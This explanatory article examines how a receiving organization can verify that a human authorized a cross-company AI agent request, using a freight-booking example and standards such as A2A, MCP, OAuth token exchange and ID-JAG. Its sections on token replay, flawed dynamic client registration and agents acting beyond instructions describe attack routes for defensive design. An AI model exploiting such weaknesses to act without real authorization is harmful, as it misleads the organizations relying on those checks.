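# Checking human authorization when one organization's AI agent calls another's

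## What the receiving organization has to decide

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as querying a database, sending a message, or placing an order. Companies first connected agents to their own systems. Some now also connect them to other companies' agents, so a buyer's agent can ask a seller's agent for a price and accept it without any employee on either side reading the exchange. The company that receives such a request has to determine whether a person with the right to authorize it did so, and on what terms, even though that person may work for a firm it has never heard of.

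*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) describes a shift from agents under a single operator to independently run agents that interact across organizational boundaries, where trust is partial and keeps changing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has an expiry date of 16 September 2026 and is not a standard, but its definitions are careful.

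### A refrigerated shipment

Maya, who works at Alder Foods, tells Alder's purchasing agent to book one refrigerated shipment for at most €4,000 and not to reveal the customer's name to anyone except the broker. Alder's agent calls the agent of Birch, a freight broker. Birch's agent then calls the agent of Cedar, a carrier that has never dealt with Alder.

Maya is the originating user, the person whose instruction started the chain. At each step, one organization calls and another receives. Birch is the receiving organization when Alder's agent calls it, and the calling organization when its own agent calls Cedar. Birch is also an intermediary, because it receives a request and passes part of it on to a third party.

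Cedar receives a message from Birch's agent with a pickup point, a destination, a temperature and a price. The message may mention Alder, and even Maya. If something in it is wrong, Cedar may well not find out until it has sent the truck.

### Identities, tokens and signatures

Authentication means establishing who someone is, and authorization means deciding what they may do. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, South treats authorization as the central question for any service: may this agent take this action, for this party, now? Authentication answers the "who" part of that question.

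Inside one company, the tools for answering this question are mature. Alder's systems form a trust domain, meaning that one organization's identities, keys and access rules govern all of them. An authorization server decides what each person or program may do and issues access tokens. A program attaches its token to each request, and the system receiving the request reads the token to determine what its holder may do. Each named permission, such as "read invoices" or "create purchase order", is called a scope. If Maya's agent has only the first scope and tries to create an order, the purchasing system refuses. Many such tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a family of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

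South regards this case as well understood. An employee asks an assistant to query the customer database, update a project tracker and fetch a page from the internal knowledge base, and all three systems rely on the same identity provider. The gaps appear when the agent calls another organization's systems. King and colleagues define a domain boundary as a line across which neither side assumes the other's memberships, credentials or policy statements are valid until the two have explicitly established trust. Without that trust, Cedar's systems have no reason to honor a token from Alder's authorization server, even though the token may be genuine.

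A digital signature helps with part of this. The signer has a private key and a mathematically linked public key, which they publish. Software uses the private key and the message to compute the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that it fits that exact message. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the message is true or, by itself, whose key was used. Cedar can attribute a signature to Alder only if something Cedar already accepts ties the key to Alder. This starting point is called a trust anchor, a key or authority that a verifier accepts without further proof, and someone at Cedar has to choose it.

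Many tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever presents them. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that such tokens, like fixed passwords for programs, do not prove identity, because a stolen copy works as well as the original. King and colleagues therefore require an agent to prove that it controls its credential's private key.

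### Delegation and impersonation

Suppose Maya had given her agent her own username and password for Birch's booking site. Birch's records would show that Maya logged in and booked a truck. This is impersonation, and Birch could not tell an order Maya placed from one her agent placed after misunderstanding her. Fisher and Galluzzo report that people commonly give agents their credentials this way. According to South, an agent's request often looks identical in the logs to one from the user.

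Delegation means giving another party some of one's authority while both parties stay identifiable. In the version South recommends, the access token identifies both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. The "sub" (subject) field holds the user's identity, and the "act" (actor) field can hold the agent's. King and colleagues require this separation because it lets the recipient write rules of the form "agent X acting for user Y may access resource Z". Birch could let Maya's agent ask for quotes but require confirmation from Maya herself before a large booking. It could also block a misbehaving agent without affecting Maya's own access.

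Two names in a token are still only a statement by whoever issued the token. When Birch's agent calls Cedar, it presents Birch's credentials, and the contents of the token that named Maya don't reach Cedar unless somebody has built a way to forward them. South finds the same gap in a much simpler chain. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, covers authorization between the agent's software and the server that offers the tool. It doesn't cover how that server then gets into the system behind it, such as Salesforce or GitHub, and developers often solve that with custom code.

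### Cedar's questions

Before Cedar commits a truck it needs answers to six questions.

- Who is calling? It could be Birch's agent or somebody using Birch's name. Of the six, this comes closest to having a routine technical answer, at least once Cedar knows which key is Birch's.
- For whom? Birch may be buying carriage in its own name, in which case Cedar might reasonably not care about Maya at all. Or Birch may be passing on Alder's order, and then Alder's existence and Maya's position there matter a good deal.
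- What did that person approve? Maya pressed no button marked "approve". She gave an instruction in ordinary language, and South stresses how much this differs from a click or a completed form, since the agent has to infer the limits of its authority from free text. Does the €4,000 include Birch's fee? Does "the customer's name" cover a delivery address that gives the customer away?
- Whose word supports this? Cedar might have only Birch's statement. It might have something that Alder signed, or the word of an outside body that vouches for one of them.
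- Which limits bind Cedar? Maya set three. The limit of one shipment reaches Cedar directly if Birch's agent gets no reply, tries again and books a second truck. The price ceiling reaches it less clearly, since Cedar sees its own price and perhaps not Alder's total. The limit on the name is odder still: if Birch obeys it, Cedar never learns the name and may never learn that there was a limit.
- Who pays if it is wrong? An unwanted truck costs money even when everybody acted honestly.

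The caller's message format settles few of these decisions. One common format is the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). According to South, it outlines how agents should authenticate but leaves many of the harder questions open, and the difficulty grows when one agent wants to restrict what later agents in the chain may do.

Cedar does not have to answer all six questions to the same standard every time. Giving a price quote costs it almost nothing, so it may only need to know that the caller is probably Birch. Dispatching a truck or disclosing where another client's goods are calls for stronger evidence. King and colleagues want the recipient to evaluate each interaction against its own policy, even between agents in the same trust domain. That seems right here, because the evidence Cedar needs depends on the action.

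### Why trust does not pass down the chain

Alder trusts Birch, and Birch trusts Cedar, but Cedar can't determine from this what Maya approved. These two trust relationships therefore don't make the chain sound from end to end.

"Trust" can refer to several different beliefs. Cedar can trust Birch's identity, meaning it believes the caller really is Birch. It can trust Birch's statements about others, so that when Birch reports that Alder wants one truck, Cedar believes that Alder does. It can also trust Birch's conduct, meaning it expects Birch to pay its invoices and keep its promises.

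Cedar has to judge Birch's identity, its conduct and the accuracy of its statements about others separately. A swindler can have a valid certificate, and a broker that always pays late may describe its clients' orders accurately. The difficult case for Cedar is a broker with a spotless payment record whose agent garbles instructions. Years of good conduct are very little evidence that Birch reports other people's wishes correctly, and Cedar may never have had occasion to check. A signature and a trust anchor can establish identity, while confidence in conduct comes from payment history, deposits and contracts. To trust statements about others, Cedar needs either a record of reports that it could verify afterwards or some evidence that does not come from Birch.

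Alder trusts Birch to find a suitable carrier and keep the customer's name confidential. Birch trusts Cedar to keep the load cold and deliver it. Both are trusting the next company down the line to behave a certain way. Cedar has to judge what happened further up the line, so it needs to trust statements, which neither of the other two relationships involves.

Suppose Cedar does decide to believe Birch about its clients. Birch's agent has only what Alder's agent sent, which was already one program's reading of Maya's words, so Cedar receives the terms after two retellings. As an invented example, if each retelling keeps the terms intact 98% of the time and errors are independent, the terms survive two retellings about 96% of the time and ten about 82% of the time. This calculation covers only accidental errors, and an intermediary that gains from changing the terms can change them every time.

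South calls this the transitive trust problem and sets a demanding standard for solving it. The system at the end of the chain must be able to verify cryptographically the whole path of delegation back to the original user, not just the last agent. Cedar could then detect whether Birch had invented an order from Alder or changed a signed one. That would be a large gain, but it would not catch a mistake by Alder's own agent, because a valid chain of signatures would preserve the agent's misreading. Nor would it determine whether Alder pays.

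### How the standards bodies have framed the problem

South's paper offers established methods for agents inside one organization's trust domain, but it lists chains of delegation between organizations among the problems still to solve. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), asks the public several of Cedar's questions: how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle authority that one party exercises on behalf of another, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorization so that nobody can plausibly deny them later. But it limits the planned project to uses inside enterprises. The initial effort expressly excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which is more or less Cedar's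 situation.

NIST has since published more, most of it preparatory. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and the NCCoE announced a summary of them on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use in place of "AI".) In the August post, NIST argued that agents need their own identities, bound to the user or system that operates them. In September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration in a software development and operations setting, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

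NIST followed with ten design principles on 27 October, summarized in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal and revocable, and its actions should be kept in a record it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

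Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* also reports an early decision to widen the scope to cover consumer uses alongside enterprise ones. This brings the work closer to Cedar's problem, because a business has little control over the agents its customers use. Fisher and Galluzzo had already called the consumer case the harder one. The practice guide, with its worked examples, has not yet been published. The notice for Galluzzo's NIST talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the demonstration project as planned.

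## What an incoming agent call says about its caller and user

Birch has to judge Alder's request from what arrives with it, which the message format limits. Alder's agent uses the A2A format here. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a post from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity and discovery software for agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats an agent like any other business application. It defines the messages and leaves identifying the sender to existing web security methods.

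### The Agent Card describes only the receiver

Before sending anything, Alder's agent reads the Agent Card for Birch's agent, a public file that lists that agent's name, version, skills, address and accepted credentials. Every agent that receives A2A calls must make a card available, usually at a fixed path on its own web domain. Alder can also find the card in a registry, or its staff can enter the details by hand. The provider's name and a digital signature are optional on the card.

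Alder learns about Birch from the card, but Birch gets no equivalent information about Alder, because a caller doesn't need a card and may not even be an agent. Alder should also check the certificate that Birch's server presents when the encrypted connection opens, but Birch sees a certificate from Alder only if it has chosen a method that requires one.

Birch makes that choice in the card's security schemes. A2A allows five kinds:

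- an API key, which is a fixed string that works like a password
- standard web authentication, such as a password or a bearer token
- OAuth 2.0
- OpenID Connect, a login layer on top of OAuth
- mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates

A card may list no scheme. It may also set separate requirements for each skill, so Birch could accept an API key for price quotes and require more for a booking.

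Alder then has to obtain the credential somewhere else. The specification calls this step "out-of-band", which could mean a partner portal, an OAuth login or an email between two administrators. Alder's agent sends the credential in the header of every request, and Birch must authenticate each request.

### Alder's request

An abridged version of the call might look like this.

```
POST /message:send HTTP/1.1
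Host: birch.example
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "alder-7d1e",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Book one refrigerated shipment, Rotterdam to Lyon, Thursday, 4 °C."},
      {"text": "Maximum €4,000."},
      {"text": "The customer is Dorval SA. Do not give that name to the carrier."}
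    ]
  }
}
```

The role "ROLE_USER" means only that the message is going from the client to the server. It does not refer to Maya, and a program running without a human user would send the same value.

Suppose Birch's own authorization server issued the token to Alder's agent, under the agent's name. Birch can then learn the following.

| What Birch wants to know | What it has |
|---|---|
| Which software is calling | The token, which leads to a client that Birch has registered |
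| Which organization is behind it | Birch's own record that this client belongs to Alder |
| Which person gave the instruction | Nothing |
| Which operation the caller wants | Free text |

So Birch knows the call is from Alder only because one of its employees registered a client and wrote "Alder Foods" next to it. The message body has no field for an organization or a user. Alder's agent could add "requested by Maya, purchasing" to the text, or put her name in the free-form metadata that A2A allows, but Birch would have no other evidence that she made the request. If Alder's agent sent the name in an extension that Birch's agent doesn't support, Birch's agent would normally ignore it and continue with the request.

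Alder's agent has also changed Maya's terms. She told it to reveal the customer's name only to the broker, but the request only forbids giving the name to the carrier, so Birch is free to tell an insurer. Birch cannot detect the change because the request does not include Maya's original words.

Birch's agent can reply to a simple question with a single message. For a booking, it would more likely create a task, A2A's record of a piece of work, with an ID, a status and eventually some results. The receiver generates the ID, so when Birch calls Cedar, Cedar creates a second task with its own ID. The protocol does not require any link between the two tasks. If Cedar later wants to know whose order its truck is carrying, Birch has to look that up in its own records.

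Birch's agent can use the message ID to recognize a request that Alder's agent has sent twice, which helps with Maya's limit of one shipment. The specification permits this check but does not require it.

### One connection for the company or one for each person

The token in the header can represent Alder as a whole or Maya alone, and Birch's card can list OAuth options for either. With the "client credentials" option, Alder's agent identifies itself to Birch's authorization server and receives a token without any person taking part. Orders from all Alder employees can then arrive under the same identity.

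With the "authorization code" option, the agent sends Maya to a login page at Birch. She signs in and approves a list of permissions. Birch's server gives the agent a one-time code, and the agent exchanges it for a token tied to her account. Birch can now cap Maya's orders at €5,000, or cut off her access without affecting her colleagues'.

The shared connection also affects privacy inside Alder. A server must show each caller only the tasks that caller may see. If Birch treats all of Alder as one caller, it can't separate Maya's shipments from a colleague's, so Alder must keep them apart.

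To set up the personal connection, either Maya needs an account at Birch or Birch has to accept logins from Alder's identity system, and somebody has to repeat this setup for each partner. Even then, the token shows only that Maya once connected this agent to Birch with certain permissions, perhaps months ago. It doesn't show that she asked for this shipment.

Some of these approaches can be combined. MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration platform, documents a policy for a gateway, a checkpoint that inspects requests before they reach the agent. The gateway checks for a secondary access token, which the caller can put in the message body. If there is none, the gateway returns a task awaiting authorization and keeps the caller's task and context IDs so the work can resume where it stopped. Birch could use something like this to keep one connection for Alder and still require a token naming Maya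 whenever money is involved. But a token in the body goes wherever the message goes, and the A2A Protocol warns that credentials sent this way can be exposed to every agent in a chain.

### Free text instead of a named operation

Birch's card might list separate skills for quoting, booking and tracking, but Alder's request doesn't select one. AGNTCY points out that neither a message nor a task has a field for the skill or operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text.

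This makes a simple rule hard to apply, such as one that lets Alder ask for quotes but not book. Suppose a message reads "Hold me a truck for Thursday if it's under €4,000." To apply the rule to this message, Birch's language model must first classify it as a quote request or a booking, and two models might well classify it differently. Birch can still enforce the rule later, when its agent calls the internal booking tool, because that call names the tool. By then the agent may already have looked up prices and contacted Cedar.

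AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation. Alder's agent would send the free text along with a skill ("book-shipment"), the actions it expects and the resources they involve. Birch could compare this with its policy before doing any work.

The declaration comes from the caller, so Birch can't treat it as proof. AGNTCY's rule is that a declaration may only narrow what the caller could already do. If Alder has permission only for quotes, declaring a booking doesn't let it book. If Alder may book but declares a quote, Birch should allow only a quote, and should refuse or ask for authorization if the text requires more.

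That last comparison still depends on a model reading the text correctly. The extension would help most when Alder's agent goes beyond what it declared, but it wouldn't help if the agent misunderstood Maya and declared the wrong thing. The extension is also only a sketch that nobody has registered, and an agent that doesn't support it would behave as it does today.

### How a pause travels back to Maya

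Sometimes the receiving agent finds out partway through a task that it needs more authority. For example, Cedar may agree to dispatch on Thursday only if the shipper accepts a €600 cancellation charge, which Birch's agent isn't authorized to accept. A2A has a task state for this, TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED, and a pause can move up the chain as follows.

1. Cedar's agent puts its task into the authorization-required state and attaches a message explaining what it needs.
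2. Birch's agent sees the pause. By default its call to Cedar returns at this point. If it chose not to wait, it has to poll Cedar or receive notifications.
3. Birch's agent may negotiate, refuse or get the approval from somebody else. Here it puts its own task for Alder into the same state, with its own explanation.
4. Alder's agent sees that second pause and asks Maya, through whatever screen or chat window Alder uses.
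5. Maya approves, and some system produces a credential, the specification's term for whatever represents her approval.
6. The credential goes to Cedar's agent, preferably over a separate secure channel and not through the chain of messages.
7. Cedar's agent resumes work. It doesn't have to wait for another message, so if Birch has stopped watching it may not notice that the truck has left.

Step 6 is awkward in this example because Cedar and Alder have no direct channel between them. The credential could go through Birch instead, in which case the specification recommends tying it to Cedar's agent, so that nobody else can use it, and encrypting anything sensitive. An experimental extension, A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), would answer such requests with digitally signed credentials that the holder presents on demand.

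Step 4 also has a weakness. Birch's agent tells Alder's agent what Cedar wants, and Maya reads Alder's agent's account of that. The protocol does not require the agents to preserve the wording, so "a €600 cancellation charge" could reach her as "the carrier's usual terms".

The pause itself doesn't give anyone permission. According to AGNTCY, the working draft of the specification forbids agents to treat the change of state as authorization for any particular operation. A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, what form it takes, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it, so the change of state can't establish any of these. Cedar's agent also controls the status of its own task, so if that status counted as permission, the agent could grant itself permission by editing a field.

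Under the draft, an approval also doesn't automatically cover later requests. Maya's acceptance of the charge doesn't cover a later message on the same task asking for a second truck, unless Cedar's software, the credential's issuer or an agreed extension provides for that.

AGNTCY has sketched a credential that would fill the gap by naming Maya, the agents acting for her, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. AGNTCY works on software for this layer, so it has an interest in describing the gap as important, but it acknowledges that it does not currently issue such a credential.

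### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Birch could also offer its booking system as a tool under MCP. The resulting authorization relationships may cross organizational boundaries (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

An MCP call names the tool to run. If Alder's agent calls "book_shipment", Birch's software can check that name against a rule without using a language model to interpret the request. This is an advantage over A2A for Birch, though it only works for operations Birch has defined in advance.

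MCP is more specific than A2A about how to establish identity. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision of 28 July, lets a client make requests on behalf of a "resource owner", the party whose account or data the server protects. Authorization is optional. Servers that callers reach over the web should follow the specification if they support authorization, but tools that run as local programs should not follow it.

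The protocol's history explains some of the unevenness. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the first release in November 2024, which had no authentication requirements for remote servers. The protocol adopted OAuth as its framework in March 2025. In June 2025 it began requiring servers to check a token's audience, meaning the server the issuer intended it for. Under that rule, Birch must refuse a token that Alder's agent obtained for a warehouse's server.

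According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, the July 2026 revision kept the audience rule and deprecated dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself with an authorization server without human review. Clients should now publish a description of themselves at a web address they control.

The security company Mindgard found that the MCP specification published on 28 July leaves out a sentence from a proposal for long-running tasks. The sentence required servers to check, at each task-related request, whether the client may access that task. A2A requires such checks on every operation. A server that skips them could show one customer's task to another customer who has learned its ID.

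### What servers do in practice

Zhou and colleagues also measured how far real servers follow these rules. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet, for traces typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A script then sent MCP's opening handshake to each one and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

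| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40% figure probably looks worse than it is, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use, and it exposed more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses to anyone who connected.

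The OAuth figure matters more for identifying Maya. About 70% of these servers lack a standard way for a person to log in and consent, because fixed keys don't provide one. At most the remaining 30% of servers can identify the user, and the share may be lower because an OAuth token can also represent a whole company.

The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth. They started from the 1,118 that allowed dynamic registration and dropped duplicates, servers that didn't respond properly, and 316 behind strict corporate access controls. All 119 had at least one flaw, and the researchers manually confirmed 325 flaws in total.

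Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the 119 servers. These flaws include letting an anonymous party register any return address, so that a deceived user's login code goes to the attacker, and accepting a client ID nobody has registered. An attacker's program can then appear on the consent page under the name of a familiar application, and Birch is wrong about which software is calling, the one thing it thought it knew for certain.

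I would not read the 100% rate as a forecast for a careful freight broker. The researchers excluded servers behind strict corporate controls, which are the most like a contract between two businesses, and every server in the final group used the procedure that MCP has since deprecated. They also did not complete attacks on real data, so the 325 are failed checks, not account takeovers. Still, the servers had adopted the recommended framework, and none had implemented all of it correctly.

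### Birch's checks on arrival

A2A gives Birch a defined answer for most technical failures. The rest depend on Birch's own rules.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Does Birch support this protocol version? | Error 400, "version not supported" |
| Is there a valid credential? | Error 401, ideally naming the accepted method |
| May this client do this? | Error 403, ideally naming the missing permission |
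| Does the task exist, and may this caller see it? | Error 404 in either case, so that callers can't probe for other people's tasks |
| Is the message complete, with any extension Birch demands? | Error 400 |
| Does the work described in the text fit the caller's permissions? | A task that Birch's agent rejects or pauses for authorization |
| Is this a new order or a repeat? | Possibly no error, and a second truck |
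| Did an authorized person approve it? | No error |

The Agentic AI Foundation warns in a guide to the new version that a missing version header means version 0.3, not the latest. Older and newer callers also format the same information differently, so Birch may have to read both formats for some time.

A request that contains nothing about Maya can pass every technical check in the table. If Birch wants every booking tied to a named person, it has to require this, for example by accepting only tokens from a personal login or by marking an extension as mandatory on its card. Callers that can't comply will get an error, and some will take their freight to another broker.

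## Carrying a user's identity and permission between authorization servers

With OAuth, Maya can sign in only at Alder instead of logging in separately at every broker. Alder's authorization server signs a short statement about her for Birch's authorization server, which issues a Birch access token in return. Birch's booking service receives that token, so it never has to interpret one from Alder.

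The method combines two specifications published as RFCs, documents in the IETF's permanent series, which includes its finished standards. RFC 8693 (2020) defines token exchange, and RFC 7523 (2015) lets a program obtain an access token by presenting a signed statement.

### Exchanging one token for another

In a token exchange, a program gives its authorization server a token and asks for a different one, usually because it needs a token that works for another recipient or grants fewer permissions. The request contains a "subject token", which represents the person the program is acting for. It may also contain an "actor token", which identifies the program acting for that person.

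The result is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named values called claims. Its "sub" and "act" claims keep Maya and her agent apart, and when several programs handle a request in turn, the act claims nest. If Alder's purchasing agent hands the work to a separate booking agent, the new token could include this:

```
{
  "sub": "maya@alder.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "alder-booking-agent",
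    "act": {
      "sub": "alder-purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost act claim identifies the current actor, here the booking agent, and the inner one identifies an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, a recipient can log earlier actors but may not use them to decide access. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) restates this rule and adds that a server must not treat unverified actor history as authority in its own right.

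The rule makes sense because a server can check the current actor's credential when the request arrives, whereas the inner names are somebody else's record of earlier actors. Birch may refuse a booking because it doesn't accept Alder's booking agent, but it may not approve one because a purchasing agent it trusts is among the inner names.

### Six steps from Alder to Birch

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) extends token exchange across trust domains. Alder's agent starts with a token from Alder that represents Maya. The draft does not cover how the agent obtained that token.

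1. The agent finds Birch's authorization server. Alder's staff may have entered the address, or Birch's booking service may publish it.
2. The agent sends its token to Alder's authorization server and names Birch's server as the destination.
3. Alder's server checks the request against its own policy and returns a signed JWT, the authorization grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to Birch's authorization server.
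5. Birch's server verifies Alder's signature, checks that the grant names it as the audience, and works out which user the subject is. It then returns an access token.
6. The agent calls Birch's booking service with that access token.

The two tokens might decode to the following. The values are invented, but the grant has the same five claims and 60-second lifetime as the draft's sample.

| Claim | Alder's grant | Birch's access token |
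|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | auth.alder.example | auth.birch.example |
| Subject (sub) | maya@alder.example | alder-maya-0417 |
| Audience (aud) | auth.birch.example | booking.birch.example |
| Issued at (iat) | 09:00:00 | 09:00:02 |
| Expires (exp) | 09:01:00 | 09:05:02 |

Birch can use an opaque string as its access token, since only its own systems have to understand it. Birch's server must refuse the request if it can't identify the subject, and it may refuse even a valid grant for policy reasons.

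Birch now has Maya's identity, signed by Alder, and Alder's assurance that a program may act for her. The shared company connection gave Birch no information about her. The grant's five claims contain no shipment, price or customer. Alder could add a price limit as another claim, but the draft doesn't define a format for one. Maya takes no part in the exchange, so while its token from Alder lasts, her agent could obtain the same grant for a truck she never asked for. The grant therefore gives Birch less than DeCock (2026) describes in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, where he writes that the receiving domain knows who originally authorized the request and what they were allowed to do. DeCock is an engineer at Duende, which sells identity software.

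The draft is not yet an RFC. The IESG (2026), the steering group that approves IETF standards, asked for final comments by 11 May and, according to DeCock, approved it over the summer. On 24 October, the version that Schwenkschuster and colleagues completed on 19 July was still in the RFC Editor's queue, waiting for a first editor. The remaining work is mostly editorial, so companies that build on the current text probably won't have to change much.

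### Forwarded, renewed and stolen grants

A grant may name several authorization servers as its audience, but Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend naming one. Suppose Alder's grant named both Birch's server and Cedar's. Birch's server could present the grant it received from Alder's agent to Cedar's server and obtain a Cedar token in Maya's name. If the grant names only Birch's server, Cedar's server has to reject it. The audience check also stops a program from using an ordinary access token as a grant. Earlier OAuth rules on audience values had a security flaw, which a document in *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* corrects across several specifications.

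Birch's server should also not issue refresh tokens to Alder's agent. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program can trade for new access tokens, so the agent could use one to keep booking trucks after Maya had logged out at Alder or lost her job. When its access token expires, the agent should instead have to ask Alder for a new grant, which Alder can refuse, or present the old grant again if it hasn't expired and Birch allows reuse.

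This gives Alder control only once the current access token expires. In a sample exchange from a related draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the grant lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. If Birch copied those values, a buyer whom Alder dismissed at ten in the morning could still have a working agent at Birch that evening.

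The grant is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it from a log in time can present it to Birch's server and receive an access token for Maya's account. Security engineers call this replay. Birch can reduce the risk in several ways:

- It can insist on short-lived grants.
- It can accept each grant only once. The agent then can't present an old grant to get another access token, so Birch has to choose between this protection and fewer trips to Alder's server.
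- It can require whoever presents a grant to authenticate as a program it knows.

A thief might also steal Maya's token inside Alder and exchange it for a grant, which would extend the break-in to a second company. Alder's server can make this harder by checking that the program asking for a grant is entitled to present that token.

Key binding makes a copied grant useless on its own. Parecki and colleagues describe how this works with DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The agent creates a key pair and sends Alder's server a proof signed with the private key. Alder's server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the grant, in a claim called "cnf". When the agent presents the grant, it sends Birch's server a new proof, and Birch's server checks that the proof's public key matches the fingerprint. A thief who has the grant but not the private key fails this check. Birch's server can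 bind its access token to the same key, which also protects the call to the booking service.

Key binding doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the agent, because that attacker can use the agent's key. If Alder's server ignores the proof, it returns an ordinary grant without an error, so the agent should check for the fingerprint before relying on the protection. Key binding is optional in both drafts, and Schwenkschuster and colleagues acknowledge that most deployed access tokens are still bearer tokens.

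In one variant, Alder's authorization server gets the Birch access token for the agent, for instance because Birch doesn't want to register each of Alder's programs. Alder's server doesn't have the agent's private key, so it verifies the agent's proof that it holds the key and passes the key's details to Birch's server. Birch's server then binds the access token to that key without having seen the agent use it.

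### Cross App Access

The chaining draft leaves the contents of the grant largely unspecified. A second draft, by Parecki and colleagues, defines them for one common case. This grant is called ID-JAG, from the initials of the second draft's title, and the pattern is better known as Cross App Access.

It relies on an identity provider, the system where a company's employees sign in. Single sign-on lets employees use that one login for many outside services. Suppose Alder's staff use a wiki from one vendor and a chat service from another, and sign in to both through Alder's identity provider. The wiki needs to display Maya's chat messages. Ordinarily, the chat vendor would ask her for consent on a web page, and Alder's identity provider would receive no information about the connection between the two services.

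With ID-JAG, the wiki sends the identity provider the assertion it received when Maya signed in. The identity provider applies Alder's policy and returns a grant, which the wiki exchanges for an access token at the chat vendor's authorization server. The chat vendor already relied on the identity provider to establish who Maya is, and now also relies on it to establish that the wiki may act for her. The vendor can still grant less access than the wiki requests, or none.

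Maya never sees a consent page during this process. Alder's administrators decide which applications may act for employees and with which scopes. The chat vendor can conclude that Maya signed in, perhaps also when and how, and that her employer lets this application act for her, but not that she asked for anything. The employer's decision is arguably the one that matters for company chat messages, but for a €4,000 purchase, Birch may also want evidence that the buyer gave the instruction.

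Every ID-JAG must contain a unique ID, an issue time and an expiry time, and must identify the issuer, the user, the receiving authorization server and the registered program that will use the grant. The receiving server authenticates the program and checks that it is the one named in the grant, so a thief would need the program's credentials to use a stolen grant.

The grant can also contain scopes or "authorization details", which are structured descriptions of what the program may do. Alder and Birch could agree on a type of detail for bookings, with a field for the maximum price. Birch would then receive Maya's €4,000 limit in signed form, though Alder's software would still have worked out the number from her instruction.

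ID-JAG is less complete for agents. A request may include an actor token and a grant may include an act claim, but the draft doesn't define how the identity provider should check the token or whether the agent's name should appear in the grant. Parecki and colleagues warn that a program could combine Maya's valid token with an unrelated agent's token and obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority. They also caution against treating the registered program as the agent's identity. If ten of Alder's agents share one registration, Birch can't tell from the required claims which of them is booking the truck.

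The method would work between Alder and Birch if Birch let Alder's staff sign in to its booking portal through Alder's identity provider. Many business portals offer this. Birch could create Maya's account automatically when her first grant arrived.

The ID-JAG draft is at an earlier stage than the chaining draft. The IETF's OAuth working group considered adopting it in August and September 2025, and the version of 21 May 2026 was still a working document. Much of the existing software comes from Okta, where Parecki works. Okta has built the identity provider's side, and its subsidiary Auth0 has built the receiving authorization server's side. Okta has also published an open-source client and a test site that plays all three roles. WSO2's identity server supports the two OAuth procedures that chaining combines, but not necessarily the ID-JAG rules on top of them. DeCock says Duende's customers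 can build chaining themselves with its token exchange features, but he does not commit to formal support. Okta's software demonstrates that the parts fit together, but it is weaker evidence that two companies using rival vendors' products could connect them without extra work.

### The same exchange from Birch to Cedar

Birch's agent now has Maya's order and needs a truck. Assume that Cedar has agreed to accept grants from Birch's authorization server. Birch's agent takes the access token it received from Alder's agent and exchanges it at Birch's authorization server for a grant to Cedar. It then trades that grant for a Cedar access token. The steps are the same six, with Birch in Alder's place. Decoded, the new grant might look like this:

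```
{
  "iss": "auth.birch.example",
  "sub": "maya@alder.example",
  "aud": "auth.cedar.example",
  "iat": 1791450120,
  "exp": 1791450180
}
```

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so this grant also lasts a minute. The name "alder" appears in it only because Birch's server wrote it there. Birch did not forward Alder's own grant, which named Birch as its audience, so Cedar receives nothing that Alder signed.

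| What Cedar wants to know | What it has |
|---|---|
| Who vouches for the request | Birch's signature, which Cedar can verify |
| Who the user is | The identifier that Birch's server chose |
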